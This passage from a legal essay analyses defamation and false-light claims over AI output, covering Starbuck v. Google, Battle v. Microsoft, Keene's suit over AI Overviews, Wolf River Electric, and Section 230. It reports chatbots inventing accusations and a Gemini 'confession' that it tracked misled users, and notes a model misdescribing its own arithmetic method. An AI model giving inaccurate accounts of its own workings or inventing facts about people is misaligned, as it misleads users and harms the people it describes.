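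Google replied that Starbuck could not ask the court to believe both that its AI constantly made things up about him and that these statements were true. Adams thought that rejecting the statements would mean assuming that everything the AI said was false, and at this stage she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour. She reasoned that the system might track its users, have counted correctly and not have been manipulated. It could also have examined its own programming and accurately reported the results. "Sensational as that theory may be", she wrote, she would not disregard it before discovery.

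Clay Calvert, a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, took up this theory of actual malice in September 2026. The full title of his *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) asks what happens when a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker". The comparison to an informer shows why the chatbot's statements are so tempting as evidence, but a language model usually lacks the inside knowledge that makes an informer worth hearing.

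To count the users it had misled, Gemini would have needed records of other people's conversations and a way to decide which answers in them were false. A chatbot may have access to search results or a user's saved notes, but not normally to the operator's logs. If Gemini had no access to those logs, it most likely made up the number, as it did the articles. It also called the number approximate but gave it to the last digit, which is a little odd. Gemini would have had even less access to executives' motives. If somebody had deliberately trained a bias into it, the training could have changed its answers without giving it any information about why.

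Models can also be wrong about their own internal workings. In the research on Claude 3.5 Haiku described earlier, Anthropic examined how the model added 36 and 59. When asked for its method, the model described carrying the one, but it had actually run two calculations in parallel, one for the rough size of the answer and one for the last digit.

The complaint itself contains good reasons for doubt. In 2023 Bard stated that Google had "acknowledged the error and apologized to Starbuck". Starbuck says no such apology took place, so by his own account a Google chatbot had already invented a fact about Google's conduct towards him. In August 2025 Gemma described its claims of sexual abuse as fabrications, then immediately stated that the women it had invented had really complained of workplace mistreatment. When a user suspects a plot and a model has just admitted an error, the model may well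 produce a confession to the plot because that is how such a conversation would continue. Whether this happened here depends partly on the prompts.

Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), calls the chatbot's supposed admissions "red herrings" and doubts that they are evidence at all. He is almost certainly right that they carry little weight, but they could still be useful as leads. Operators often give a chatbot hidden instructions, which it might repeat accurately, and some systems have access to account data. Lawyers can check such statements against the logs, instructions and training records, and any proof would come from those records.

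One piece of Starbuck's evidence about bias is better than the rest because it concerns what a chatbot did. Bard produced arguments for executing him, but refused when asked to argue that "AOC", the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, should be put to death for offending people. A single pair of prompts can't show much, especially as she is far better known than he is and Bard may have had stronger protections for famous names. But anyone with access to the model could repeat the comparison with many matched pairs of people, which would provide better evidence than any number of confessions.

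When a user challenges a model about its own conduct, the model should therefore report only what it can see. It can review the current conversation, say that it has no source for the accusation and withdraw it without replacing it with another. It should say that it cannot see what it told other people. It should not claim to have alerted the company unless it has used a working channel to do so. It should not assure the user that nobody built a bias into it, or say that somebody did, because it cannot tell which is true. This is partly to be fair to Google's staff, because saying that executives rigged a product to ruin a critic accuses them of serious misconduct, and the rule against making accusations without a source also applies to them.

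### What a warning should set in motion

Volokh argued for a duty to act in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a 2023 draft published on The Volokh Conspiracy. A company designing a model will rarely know that the model will defame a particular person. But suppose a man whom Volokh calls R.R. writes to the company that its chatbot attributes quotations to articles that do not contain them and reports a federal prosecution that never happened. An employee can check both points with a search, and then someone at the company knows the claim is false. If the company does not act fairly promptly and the claim keeps appearing, the company is publishing it knowing that it is false, or at least recklessly.

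Volokh proposes a filter that runs after the model has written its answer. The company would keep a table of assertions it knows to be false, compare each answer with the table and remove any match. The filter need not be perfect, and a company that takes reasonable steps would not be liable for knowing defamation. The company also would not have to investigate every dispute. If the model accurately reports an allegation from a credible source and the subject merely denies it, Volokh is inclined not to hold the company liable.

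Volokh's best analogy is with a reporter who phones the subject of a story and is told that the guilty plea she is about to report never happened. She has to look into it, however many such calls her newspaper makes in a year. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the US Supreme Court found actual malice where a newspaper had audiotapes that might have cleared the plaintiff and nobody listened to them. Volokh also points out that bookshops, which write nothing, can be liable for a libellous book once they have been told about it. A company whose own program writes the libel should have at least as much responsibility. The abstract of the final article, *Large Libel Models?*, claims only that refusing to act after actual notice "might" satisfy the actual malice standard.

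Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a think tank, builds on Volokh's article but would give companies much more protection. He starts from Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. In James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) he suggests that a company should lose the shield only under five conditions:

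1. The model itself invented a specific factual claim.
2. The user did not ask for the claim or supply it.
3. The victim sent a notice with the exact prompt and output, and explained why the claim is false.
4. The victim suffered concrete harm.
5. The company then failed to act within a reasonable time.

The third condition is too strict. The woman from the mothers' group told Starbuck what she had heard, and he had no way of knowing what anyone had typed. Most people who learn that a chatbot has defamed them will hear it from someone else, such as an acquaintance or employer. A prompt helps the company reproduce the error, but a clear statement of the false claim and a reason to think it false should be enough to start a check.

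A duty to check a disputed statement does not require the company to delete it, which mostly solves the problem of false notices. A convicted fraudster can also complain and deny the conviction. If the company removes whatever anybody complains about, its model will gradually lose true, unflattering facts that tenants, patients and voters have good reason to want. The employee should look for the court record and leave the statement alone if the record exists. Invented claims are usually much easier to check than contested ones, since the employee can look up, for example, whether an article appeared in *Rolling Stone*. When a claim is harder to check, because the record is sealed or an old report is in a language nobody on the team reads, the model can describe the dispute or leave the matter out.

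All this costs money, and Volokh concedes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* that allowing any such claims will bring many more of them, "sound or not". A cautious legal department will also tend to delete disputed statements, because a company that ignores a valid complaint may be sued, while one that suppresses a true fact will seldom hear from the readers who needed it.

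A company will be especially nervous when the complaint comes from somebody powerful. Starbuck had sued Meta before he sued Google, over false claims that included one that he had joined the Capitol riot. He found them in August 2024, when a Harley-Davidson dealership that disliked his campaign against the company posted a screenshot from Meta's chatbot, Fortune reports. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on "ideological and political bias" in its AI. Eight days after he sued Google, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Pichai that Gemma had produced a fabricated rape allegation against her, set during a 1987 campaign for the state senate, though she first ran for that office in 1998. Within days Google took Gemma out of AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and said it had never intended the model for consumers' factual questions.

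Starbuck and Blackburn both appear to have had a real grievance, and Google was right to respond to Blackburn. But a letter from Tamsin Orrelby, the invented bridge engineer, should get the same check, even though she has no lawyers, large following or Senate seat. Protecting accurate claims matters just as much, so a senator who demands the removal of a well-documented scandal should get nothing, however angry the letter.

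The hardest practical problem is that a model can repeat a false claim in new words. Starbuck's accusers included a Caitlin, two Heathers, several Jessicas and a Brittany McPhail, so a filter that looked for one name or one article would have missed the next version. A broader table entry for any claim that someone had accused him of sexual misconduct would have caught nearly all of these. It would also have blocked a sentence explaining that the accusations were false, and it would have missed the claim about the car park shooting. Using a second language model to compare meanings instead of words should reduce both kinds of error, but the table still can't include false stories that the model hasn't made up yet.

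A correction also has to reach every product that could repeat the claim. According to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, Meta's voice feature was still repeating the claim that Starbuck had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct over the Capitol riot in April 2025, after the company had supposedly fixed the problem. An apology in a chat usually affects only the rest of that conversation, which is why Gemma could retract the accusations against Starbuck on 14 August and produce them again the same day. A model that has made such an error should tell the user how to report it to a person who can act on it.

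Treating one verified complaint as evidence of a wider fault is better than blocking the person's name altogether, as some companies do, because a block also stops true statements. If a model has falsely accused Starbuck of sexual assault, engineers should test whether it invents other crimes or accuses other people, and train it to leave out serious accusations it can't find a source for. This matters particularly for Gemma, because people can download it and run it on their own machines, where Google can't filter its answers.

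## Battle v. Microsoft and Keene v. Google: AI search answers that misdescribe people

Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbots accused him of crimes that never happened, whereas *Battle v. Microsoft* involved real crimes committed by someone other than Battle.

Jeffery Battle is a US Air Force veteran who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and does business as "The Aerospace Professor". Jeffrey Leon Battle, who spells his first name differently, went to prison after trying to join the Taliban shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In May 2023, while promoting his autobiography, the professor discovered that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was conflating the two men.

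### Two biographies and a "however"

A search for "Jeffery Battle" brought up a paragraph at the top of the results. It began by correctly listing the professor's company, military service, teaching post and three degrees. It continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison", then gave the charges, seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States, and mentioned two further years for refusing to testify before a grand jury. A link led to the Wikipedia page about Jeffrey Leon Battle.

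Browning (2026), in *Libel by Chatbot?*, calls this "libel by juxtaposition", in which true information about two people appears to concern only one. The facts were true in their sources, but calling the second sentence true is a bit generous. On a page about the terrorist, "Battle was sentenced to eighteen years" is true because the page has already established which Battle it means. In a paragraph about the professor, the same words refer to the professor and are false. "However" makes the error worse by presenting the prison term as a surprising turn in a respectable career. Deleting it would not have been enough, since the surname alone would still have pointed to the wrong man. A program that compared the sentence with its source word for word would have missed the error.

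Newspapers made this kind of mistake long before search engines did. In a case Browning cites, the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* reported the indictment of a lawyer named Eugene Fitzhugh but printed a photograph of another lawyer, J. Michael Fitzhugh. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a verdict for J. Michael Fitzhugh because the newspaper had been negligent. If negligence was also the standard for Battle, he had a promising claim, since the spelling, the middle name and the careers all pointed to two different people.

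Battle had also complained through Bing's reporting form, received a case number and exchanged emails with the Bing team. The text disappeared several times and then came back in another place or under another web address. On 23 June 2023 a lawyer sent Microsoft a formal demand on his behalf, and on 7 July Battle sued, representing himself and asking for $25 million.

No judge considered whether the paragraph was defamatory. Battle had a Microsoft account, and its services agreement covered Bing and required disputes to go to a private arbitrator instead of a court. In October 2024 Judge Lydia Kay Griggsby held that the agreement bound him, sent the claims to arbitration and put the lawsuit on hold. Quinn Emanuel warns that the case may therefore produce no published guidance. Someone who had never accepted the agreement could have suffered the same harm and kept the right to go to court.

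### The informant and the killer

James "Jimmy" Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to work as an FBI informant in prison and gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Hall was eventually convicted, and Keene got his own conviction expunged. His memoir about the experience became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

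In May and June 2025, according to Keene, Google's AI Overviews answered the searches "Jimmy Keene net worth" and "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" with false statements about him. Three of the four Overviews he sued over described him as serving life without parole. One of these gave his crime as murdering three women, and another gave his location as Butner, North Carolina. The other Overview stated that he "was convicted of drug trafficking". Each Overview cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements. He complained three times, and each time Google apologised and blamed its AI.

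Google's system appears to have confused Keene with Hall, but nobody has shown that it did. Murdered women and a life sentence fit Hall, the man Keene was informing on, much better than they fit Keene, and a named prison is the sort of detail that tends to come from a real person's record. But the system could also have picked up another prisoner named Keene or made the claim up. According to one Overview in his complaint, the name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth", which would fit a namesake just as well. Google told Keene only that the cause was unknown.

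If Hall was the source, the conflation differed in kind from Battle's. The names Keene and Hall are nothing alike, but the two men are part of the same story, so text about one often mentions the other. Something similar may have happened to Brian Hood, the Australian whistleblower. Witnesses, investigators and victims all face this risk because their names regularly appear next to somebody else's crime, and a check for shared names would not protect them.

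On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in Chicago, allowed Keene to proceed over the three life-sentence Overviews but not the one about drug trafficking, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). He probably excluded the drug-trafficking Overview because it was too close to the truth. Defamation requires a material falsehood, and Keene had pleaded guilty to conspiring to distribute drugs. A careful answer would still have mentioned the expungement and the work for the FBI that led to it.

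According to Mealey's, *Google* (2026), Google argued in January that its disclaimers kept ordinary users from believing that the Overviews conveyed facts. Durkin left that argument undecided for now, because the parties disagree about whether any disclaimer appeared. Google also argued that readers could easily have checked the linked Wikipedia article. Durkin replied that none of the cases Google cited showed that a link to correct information undoes a defamatory statement. He thought the link made things worse, because it suggests to readers that the Overview summarises verifiable facts and that they need not look further.

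He also thought *Walters* was a poor comparison, because the journalist in that case had chosen to use a chatbot and had received repeated warnings. Someone who searches Google for "Jimmy Keene net worth" wants a fact, and many such people would have no reason to open the source.

This seems right for most readers. A landlord about to reject an applicant as a murderer might well click through to Wikipedia, but a viewer of *Black Bird* who is idly curious about Keene's money probably would not. One of the Overviews also falsely attributed its incorrect claim that Keene had a life sentence to Wikipedia. The words "according to Wikipedia" would have made readers who trust Wikipedia more likely to believe the claim.

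Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report on a small website that covers AI lawsuits. He drops the drug trafficking Overview and adds several from 2026:

- 15 June: he is serving life without parole in Butner.
- 8 July: he is a "successful drug/gun dealer".
- 27 September: he is a "former drug-dealing kingpin".
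- 28 September: he received ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy.

Keene denies that he ever sold guns, faced a weapons charge or was a kingpin. The Butner claim helps his case most because it repeats one he had complained about a year earlier. As a limited public figure, he has to prove actual malice. A repetition after three apologies is decent evidence that Google knew of the problem, but he must still connect that knowledge to the people responsible for the later Overview. The September statements came after Durkin's ruling, but they are harder to judge. The weapons conspiracy claim is plainly factual, but Google could argue that "kingpin" is only a colourful word for a man who did deal in drugs.

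The amount Keene wants is unclear. The first page of the complaint gives the amount as at least $2.5 million, while a later paragraph gives it as "$250.000.000", with full stops where the commas should be. Google had not answered the new complaint by mid-October.

### Customers who believed it

Mark Walters agreed that ChatGPT's accusation had not harmed him. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, has much better evidence of harm. As a company, it gets little protection from rights that cover a person's dignity or personal data, but it can still sue for defamation. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that four of its officers are also plaintiffs because some Overviews named them.

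In September 2024 Wolf River's employees found an Overview stating that the Minnesota attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. There was a real lawsuit, filed in 2022, but it was against other solar companies and lenders. The complaint, served as Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), compares the Overview with the four sources it cited:

| Source cited in the Overview | What Wolf River alleges about it |
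|---|---|
| *Star Tribune* article on hidden fees in solar sales | Does not mention a lawsuit by the attorney general against Wolf River |
| Customer review on Angie's List | Is not a news report and mentions no such lawsuit |
| Attorney general's announcement | Lists ten solar-related parties and never mentions Wolf River |
| KROC News article on the lawsuit | Names the companies and lenders, and never mentions Wolf River |

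Wolf River claims that the attorney general's announcement and the KROC article do not mention it at all. Its denials about the *Star Tribune* article cover only particular accusations, so that article may have mentioned Wolf River in a story about hidden fees, which the system then combined with a lawsuit about similar conduct by other firms. Browning puts this case under "libel by hallucination", but conflation seems the better description, since the lawsuit existed and only the defendant was wrong. A later Overview went further and included Wolf River among the "solar lending companies" that the state had sued, though Wolf River does not lend money.

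Google's autocomplete may have spread the claim. Wolf River alleges that people who typed its name got suggestions such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement", and that selecting one produced another false Overview. Google says its suggestions reflect common searches. If so, customers who looked up the rumour could have made the suggestion more likely to appear for others.

The company noticed the cancellations in late 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had backed out after Google searches led them to believe the company had settled with the attorney general. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even though the chief executive had assured them the claims were false, which is good evidence that the customer believed the Overview and acted on it.

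Wolf River's total damages are more doubtful. The company first put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, then three months later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) values the specific lost business in the complaint at "many hundreds of thousands of dollars". To recover the larger sums, Wolf River will have to show how many other customers left, or never called, because of Google rather than prices, competitors or its real reviews. Volokh still considers Wolf River's case considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because the company appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of tangible losses.

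In a statement quoted by Futurism, Google said that most Overviews are accurate and that it acted quickly once it learned of the problem. Wolf River alleges in its complaint that the text was still online in March 2025, six months after employees found it, but whether Google acted quickly depends on when it was told. No court has ruled on these claims. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the 30-day deadline, and in January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota state court.

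In *Murray v. Alphabet*, a private individual living in Utah alleges that an AI Overview invented sex crime allegations against him. According to his account, quoted in Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*, strangers questioned him in shops and petrol stations, his partner's family confronted him, and his cleaners stopped coming after their mother called him a "sex offender" and spread the label around town. He also alleges lost clients, cancelled contracts and a growing threat of bankruptcy. He has not yet proved any of this, and the quoted passages give no figures. The last reported step was the case's removal to federal court.

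Murray says that many people refused to hear his explanation or did not believe it because they trusted Google's answer. This is a strong reason to doubt that a correction can repair the damage. Unlike the journalist in *Walters*, Murray's neighbours apparently had no easy way to check the answer, and a stranger at a petrol station is unlikely to see a later correction.

The same kind of error has led to legal disputes in other countries, several of which ended early. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, learned of an Overview that called him a sex offender when a First Nation near Halifax confronted him with it and cancelled his concert. Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* reports that the First Nation later apologised publicly. He sued in Ontario for $1.5 million but ended the case in July 2026, according to 105.9 The Region (2026), so there was no ruling on whether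 Google was liable. In Australia, Hood sent OpenAI a formal notice in March 2023 and then decided not to sue. A newer version of ChatGPT described him correctly, and he would have had to prove how many people had seen the old answer, which would have been expensive.

Some foreign courts have ruled on related errors. Browning mentions a Japanese court that found for a businessman after Google's autocomplete linked his name to crimes he had not committed. The Munich case over AI Overviews is closer to Wolf River's. UTS (2026), an Australian university, explains that publishers in that case complained that Google had attached a warning about another company to them.

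### When a summary rewords its sources

Under Section 230, no court may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". Someone falsely accused of murder on a web page can therefore sue the page's author but not the search engine that links to it. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. An AI Overview uses other people's pages but has its own wording, so it is not obvious whether Google counts as a content provider for it.

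Quinn Emanuel considers it unsettled whether Section 230 protects AI-generated content. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of their discussion, Volokh and Bambauer explain why it "offers no protection for AI-generated content". Browning reaches a similar conclusion by applying a test that courts already use for websites, under which a service loses its immunity if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. He argues that a company does so when its system produces a libellous accusation from text that contains none.

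Keene should meet that test easily. The Wikipedia page did not mention a life sentence, so Google had no other provider to blame for that claim. Murray is in the same position if, as he alleges, the accusations appeared only in the Overview.

Google has a much stronger defense when an Overview faithfully summarizes a false page. Suppose a local news site wrongly reports that Tamsin Orrelby, the imaginary bridge engineer, took bribes, and an Overview repeats the story in fewer words. The accusation came from the site, and Google's shorter wording adds nothing to the falsehood. Browning's own test therefore seems to protect the summary, even though a model wrote it. An opponent could point to the phrase "in part", or argue that an Overview lends the story Google's authority. But ranking the page first in search results also lends it authority, and the shield covers that.

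Battle's case is harder. Every fact in the paragraph came from somewhere else, so Microsoft could argue that it had only arranged other people's information, as search engines do. The counterargument is that a results page listing both Battles still shows two men, while Bing's paragraph presented them as one, a claim found in neither biography. If that is correct, Microsoft itself contributed the defamatory claim.

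Omissions may give courts the most trouble. Browning imagines an AI-written article that describes the manslaughter case against the actor Alec Baldwin but leaves out its dismissal. The AI has added nothing false, and choosing extracts closely resembles the selection that Section 230 protects, but the reader is left with a false belief that the full source would have corrected. According to Reason, the eighth and ninth US lawsuits on Volokh's count allege mischaracterisation rather than outright invention, so a court may have to address a similar problem fairly soon.

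Even if a developer is immune from liability for faithful summaries, and Orrelby would have to sue the news site instead, the developer still has to decide what its model should do with the false story about her. If only one local site reports a bribery accusation, the model should at least name the site and say that it found no other report. It may do better to leave the accusation out if the user asked about something else.

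### Whose record is it?

The first norm is to establish which person a source is about before using it. A shared name is weak evidence of identity. Suppose 20 people in a country have the same name, and a court report identifies a convicted fraudster only by that name. If each of the 20 is equally likely to be the fraudster, the chance that it is the person the user asked about is 5%.

Now suppose the report also gives a county, and it matches. If each of the 19 others had a 1 in 50 chance of living there, the probability rises to 1/(1 + 19/50), or about 72%. A model that accepted this as a match would accuse the wrong person more than a quarter of the time. If the age also matches, and each of the others had an independent 1 in 40 chance of matching it, the probability is about 99%. Real details are seldom so independent, because people with the same name often belong to the same family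 and live in the same area. One matching detail might be enough to credit someone with a chess prize, but it is not enough to attribute a criminal record to them.

Conflicting details also require judgement. Bing's system should have treated the unusual spelling of Battle's name as a sign that it might be confusing two people, but newspapers misspell names, some people change their names when they marry, and most Arabic or Russian names can be spelled several ways in English. A model that rejected every page with a variant spelling would lose a lot of accurate information. The professor's career was a better clue, since nothing connected an aviation lecturer with a man in prison for seditious conspiracy.

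The second norm is to say when a name is shared. If a user types only "Jeffery Battle", a model can describe the two men separately, with full names and occupations, or ask which one the user means. If the user has asked about the aerospace professor, though, mentioning the terrorist may create suspicion about the professor. It makes sense to mention him when the user is likely to come across his record anyway, for instance during a background check. The model should then state plainly, in the same sentence that mentions the conviction, that it belongs to someone else.

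When the error does not come from the person's name, as in Keene's case, the model has to check who did what. Before it writes that Keene is serving a life sentence, it should find the passage that mentions the life sentence and work out whom the passage is about. It should check each claim this way even when it has found the right Wikipedia page. This matters most when a model combines several pages, which is where Hirsch and colleagues found many of the faults in research reports.

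The third norm is to attribute to a source only what it contains, so a page cited for a claim about a person must support the claim about that person. The attorney general's announcement supported a claim about deceptive solar companies, but not one about Wolf River. Developers could have a second model check the citations before an answer appears, and remove any serious accusation that the cited page doesn't support. Removing only the citation would be a mistake, because readers would still see the accusation and would find it even harder to discover the error.

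False attribution can also harm the source. According to a Quinn Emanuel report, the Indian news agency ANI is suing OpenAI in Delhi over material that ANI says ChatGPT invented and attributed to it, including an interview with a politician that never took place. Readers who believed the interview would be misled about the politician, and readers might blame ANI if they discovered it was fake.

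## False light: portrayals that mislead without accusing

Walters, Starbuck and the people whom search summaries misdescribed all complained about accusations. A model can also misdescribe someone without accusing them. If asked for a profile of Tamsin Orrelby, the imaginary bridge engineer, it might invent that she cried when the council suspended her, or that she had wanted to build bridges since she was six. Few readers would think less of her for either detail, so she would have no defamation claim. False light is the American claim that comes closest to covering such details.

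False light is one of four privacy wrongs. A Kentucky decision in OpenCasebook's *Invasion of Privacy* lists the others as intruding on someone's seclusion, appropriating their name or likeness, and publicising their private life. Chicago-Kent Law Review's *2012 Summer Candidacy Program Materials* (2012) trace the group to late-nineteenth-century proposals and describe its adoption by the states as relatively widespread. Of the four, state courts have been most reluctant to accept false light.

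### The four elements

Under section 652E of the second Restatement of Torts, which SeltzerWiki reproduces, a plaintiff has to establish that:

1. the defendant gave publicity to a matter concerning the plaintiff;
2. the matter placed the plaintiff before the public in a false light;
3. a reasonable person would find that false light highly offensive;
4. the defendant knew, or recklessly disregarded, both that the matter was false and that it would put the plaintiff in a false light.

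A false light claim does not require harm to reputation. The offensiveness requirement keeps out trivial complaints instead. According to the Restatement's comments, a wrong home address would not normally qualify, even if the writer got it wrong on purpose. The portrayal has to misrepresent the person's character, history, activities or beliefs in a major way. The fault requirement is effectively actual malice, and it applies to private people as well as public figures, although the American Law Institute left open whether negligence might sometimes be enough.

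Publicity requires a much wider audience than defamation's "publication", which needs only one reader. A comment in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts, § 652* (1977) defines publicity as telling the public at large, or telling so many people that the matter is "substantially certain to become one of public knowledge". Telling one person or a small group is not enough. A newspaper article qualifies even if the paper has few readers, and so does a speech to a large audience. In 2003 the Minnesota Supreme Court applied this definition and held that a company did not give publicity to the names and Social Security numbers of 204 employees when it faxed them to 16 managers.

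### Three true stories with invented details

In September 1952 three escaped convicts held James Hill, his wife and their five children hostage in their Pennsylvania home for 19 hours. They hurt nobody, and Hill told reporters that they had been courteous. *The Desperate Hours*, a novel and then a Broadway play, told a similar story in which the convicts were violent. In 1955 *Life* magazine presented the play as a re-enactment of what had happened to the Hills. Its photographs showed actors in the family's former house, including one playing a "daring daughter" who bites a convict's hand. An early draft had called the play "somewhat fictionalized", but an editor cut those words.

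Hill sued under New York's privacy statute, which restricts the use of a person's name for advertising or trade, and won $30,000. In *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967), the US Supreme Court set the award aside. It held that anyone suing under the statute over a false report on a matter of public interest must prove that the publisher knew the report was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The trial judge had not told the jury that it had to find this. A defamation suit would have had little chance, because the invented scenes made the Hills look brave.

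*Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing Co.* (1974) is the clearest example of an invented scene. Melvin Cantrell died when a bridge over the Ohio River collapsed in December 1967. Some months later, a reporter and a photographer from the Cleveland *Plain Dealer* visited his home and talked to his children while his widow, Margaret, was out. The article said that she wore the same expressionless mask as at the funeral and refused to talk about what had happened, as if the reporter had seen her. It also exaggerated the family's poverty. The Supreme Court restored a jury's award of $60,000 because the reporter must have known that he had not met her on that visit. Margaret Cantrell would have found it hard to show that the article had damaged her reputation, because grief and poverty are not disgraceful.

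The baseball pitcher Warren Spahn sued over a flattering children's biography, *The Warren Spahn Story*. The book gave him a Bronze Star he had never won and made up his private thoughts and his conversations with his wife. Its author had relied on newspaper and magazine clippings and had not interviewed Spahn or his family. The publisher, Julian Messner, argued that children's books normally contain invented dialogue, but New York's highest court upheld an injunction and $10,000 in damages. After *Hill*, the Supreme Court told the New York court to reconsider. It reached the same result in late 1967, because an author who makes up dialogue knows that it is false.

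*Spahn v. Messner* is weaker support for false light than it looks. Spahn sued under the same New York statute as Hill, and New York does not recognise the common-law false light claim. The statute covers commercial use of a name, so the court never had to decide whether a reasonable person would find an undeserved medal highly offensive. Under section 652E, Spahn might well have lost on the medal, though the invented marriage scenes would have given him a better argument.

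These writers all had some facts but needed more to fill a photo spread, a magazine feature or a book. A model is in much the same position when a user asks for an 800-word profile of someone and it has found only three facts about them.

### Why some states refuse the claim

The Texas Supreme Court rejected false light in 1994, in *Cain v. Hearst*. The plaintiff, who was serving a life sentence for murder, objected to a newspaper's account of his criminal past. The majority thought false light largely duplicates defamation but lacks many of its procedural limits, and so threatens free speech more.

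A Florida case shows what can happen without those limits. Joe Anderson, who owned a road-building company, sued over a Gannett newspaper article that he said implied he had murdered his wife, although it also reported that the authorities had ruled her death a hunting accident. He had missed the two-year deadline for defamation, so he relied on false light, and a jury awarded him $18.28 million. An appeals court threw out the award, and in 2008 the Florida Supreme Court refused to recognise false light claims.

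In *Jews for Jesus v. Rapp*, Florida's Supreme Court declined to recognize false light claims. Edith Rapp, who was Jewish, alleged that the group's newsletter had falsely reported that she had accepted its beliefs. To the newsletter's readers, this was praise. The court thought false light mostly duplicated defamation and worried that speakers could not predict what a jury would find highly offensive. But it also held that a statement can be defamatory if it lowers someone in the eyes of a "substantial and respectable minority" of the community, so people like Rapp may still be able to sue for defamation.

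Minnesota declined to recognise false light in *Elli Lake, et al., pet., Appellants, vs. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc., et al* (Blatz, 1998), a case that began when two women accused Wal-Mart's employees of circulating a nude photograph of them. The court accepted the other three privacy wrongs but rejected false light, reasoning that plaintiffs had rarely won on it alone and that the small category of falsehoods not covered by defamation did not justify the risk of chilling speech. It declined to recognise the claim only "at this time", but no later Minnesota appellate decision appears to have changed this. Wolf River Electric's officers are therefore unlikely to be able to use false light in their Minnesota suit against Google.

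Academic critics had made similar arguments. Osorio's law review note on the subject cites J. Clark Kelso's 1992 article, "False Light Privacy: A Requiem", among others.

Other courts were not persuaded. In *Charmaine West, et al. v. Media General Convergence, Inc, et al* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 652E with modifications. It reasoned that falsely attributing beliefs or qualities to someone can be offensive without harming their reputation, and that defamation law offers no remedy in such cases. To prevent plaintiffs from using false light to avoid defamation's deadlines, as Anderson had tried to do, the court applied those deadlines to false light claims. Ohio's highest court also adopted the claim in *Welling v. Weinfeld* (2007), reasoning that defamation law does not fully protect privacy.

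The defenders of false light seem right that it doesn't duplicate defamation. The Hills, Margaret Cantrell and Spahn would all have struggled in a defamation suit. Florida's wider definition would not have helped Spahn, because winning a Bronze Star doesn't lower a man's reputation even among a respectable minority. The worry about speech is more serious, because an editor who can't tell what a jury will find highly offensive may drop an accurate but unsparing portrait.

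However, both objections are weak when applied to a behavioural norm. Duplication is a reason not to allow two lawsuits over one wrong, but a norm against inventing scenes creates no lawsuits. The norm can also be clearer than the tort, because a model can check whether a detail has a source without guessing how offensive it is. A version of the chilling problem would return if developers told models to avoid any portrayal that its subject might dislike. If a minister's colleagues found her evasive, a model should still be able to report that.

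### One answer or thousands

A chatbot normally answers one person at a time. If it tells a landlord that Orrelby cried over her suspension, that is publication but almost certainly not publicity, a distinction The Volokh Conspiracy draws when discussing AI output. An AI Overview is closer to a newspaper article, since Google may show it to anyone who enters the same search.

Repeated private answers are harder to classify. A company that posts the same letter to a million homes has told the public, even though each copy arrives privately. But a chatbot's wording varies, and only some users may get the false detail. Suppose it appears in 2% of answers about a person. If 200,000 people ask about a famous actor in a year, about 4,000 will read it, and the actor has a decent argument for publicity. If 50 people ask about Orrelby, about one will read it. The publicity requirement therefore favours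 people whom many users look up, but a model is more likely to produce false details about people who rarely appear in its training data.

Orrelby's one reader could be her employer, and that might matter more to her than 4,000 strangers reading it. Some Illinois courts have relaxed the publicity requirement when a small audience has a special relationship with the plaintiff, such as co-workers, but most states have not clearly followed them.

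A plaintiff would also have trouble proving fault. Spahn's biographer knew that he had made up the dialogue, whereas employees of a chatbot company may learn of an invented scene only when somebody complains. Volokh concludes in *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, that courts should probably treat false light claims over AI output like defamation claims. He is less sure that mere distress justifies burdening AI companies, but thinks that a company which already blocks defamatory statements after a complaint could also block statements that put someone in a false light without much extra harm to its product.

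Truong, in *Reputation (Not Taylor's Version)*, describes AI-generated pictures and videos of the singer Taylor Swift supporting Donald Trump. One post had over 10.3 million views. Supporting a presidential candidate is not disgraceful, but the fakes misrepresented her politics. Truong thinks a right of publicity claim is probably unavailable where nobody made or shared the fakes for a commercial purpose. False light could fill that gap, although the obvious defendants would be the people who made and posted the fakes.

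### What plaintiffs have pleaded

No court seems to have ruled on a false light claim over a chatbot's text. Some less publicised complaints may include such a claim, but Starbuck's does not. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) describes a single count of defamation per se, which requires no proof of specific loss. Starbuck lives in Tennessee, which recognises false light, and Google argued that Tennessee law should apply. If Gemini's count of misled users were reliable, it would be easy to show the publicity that false light requires.

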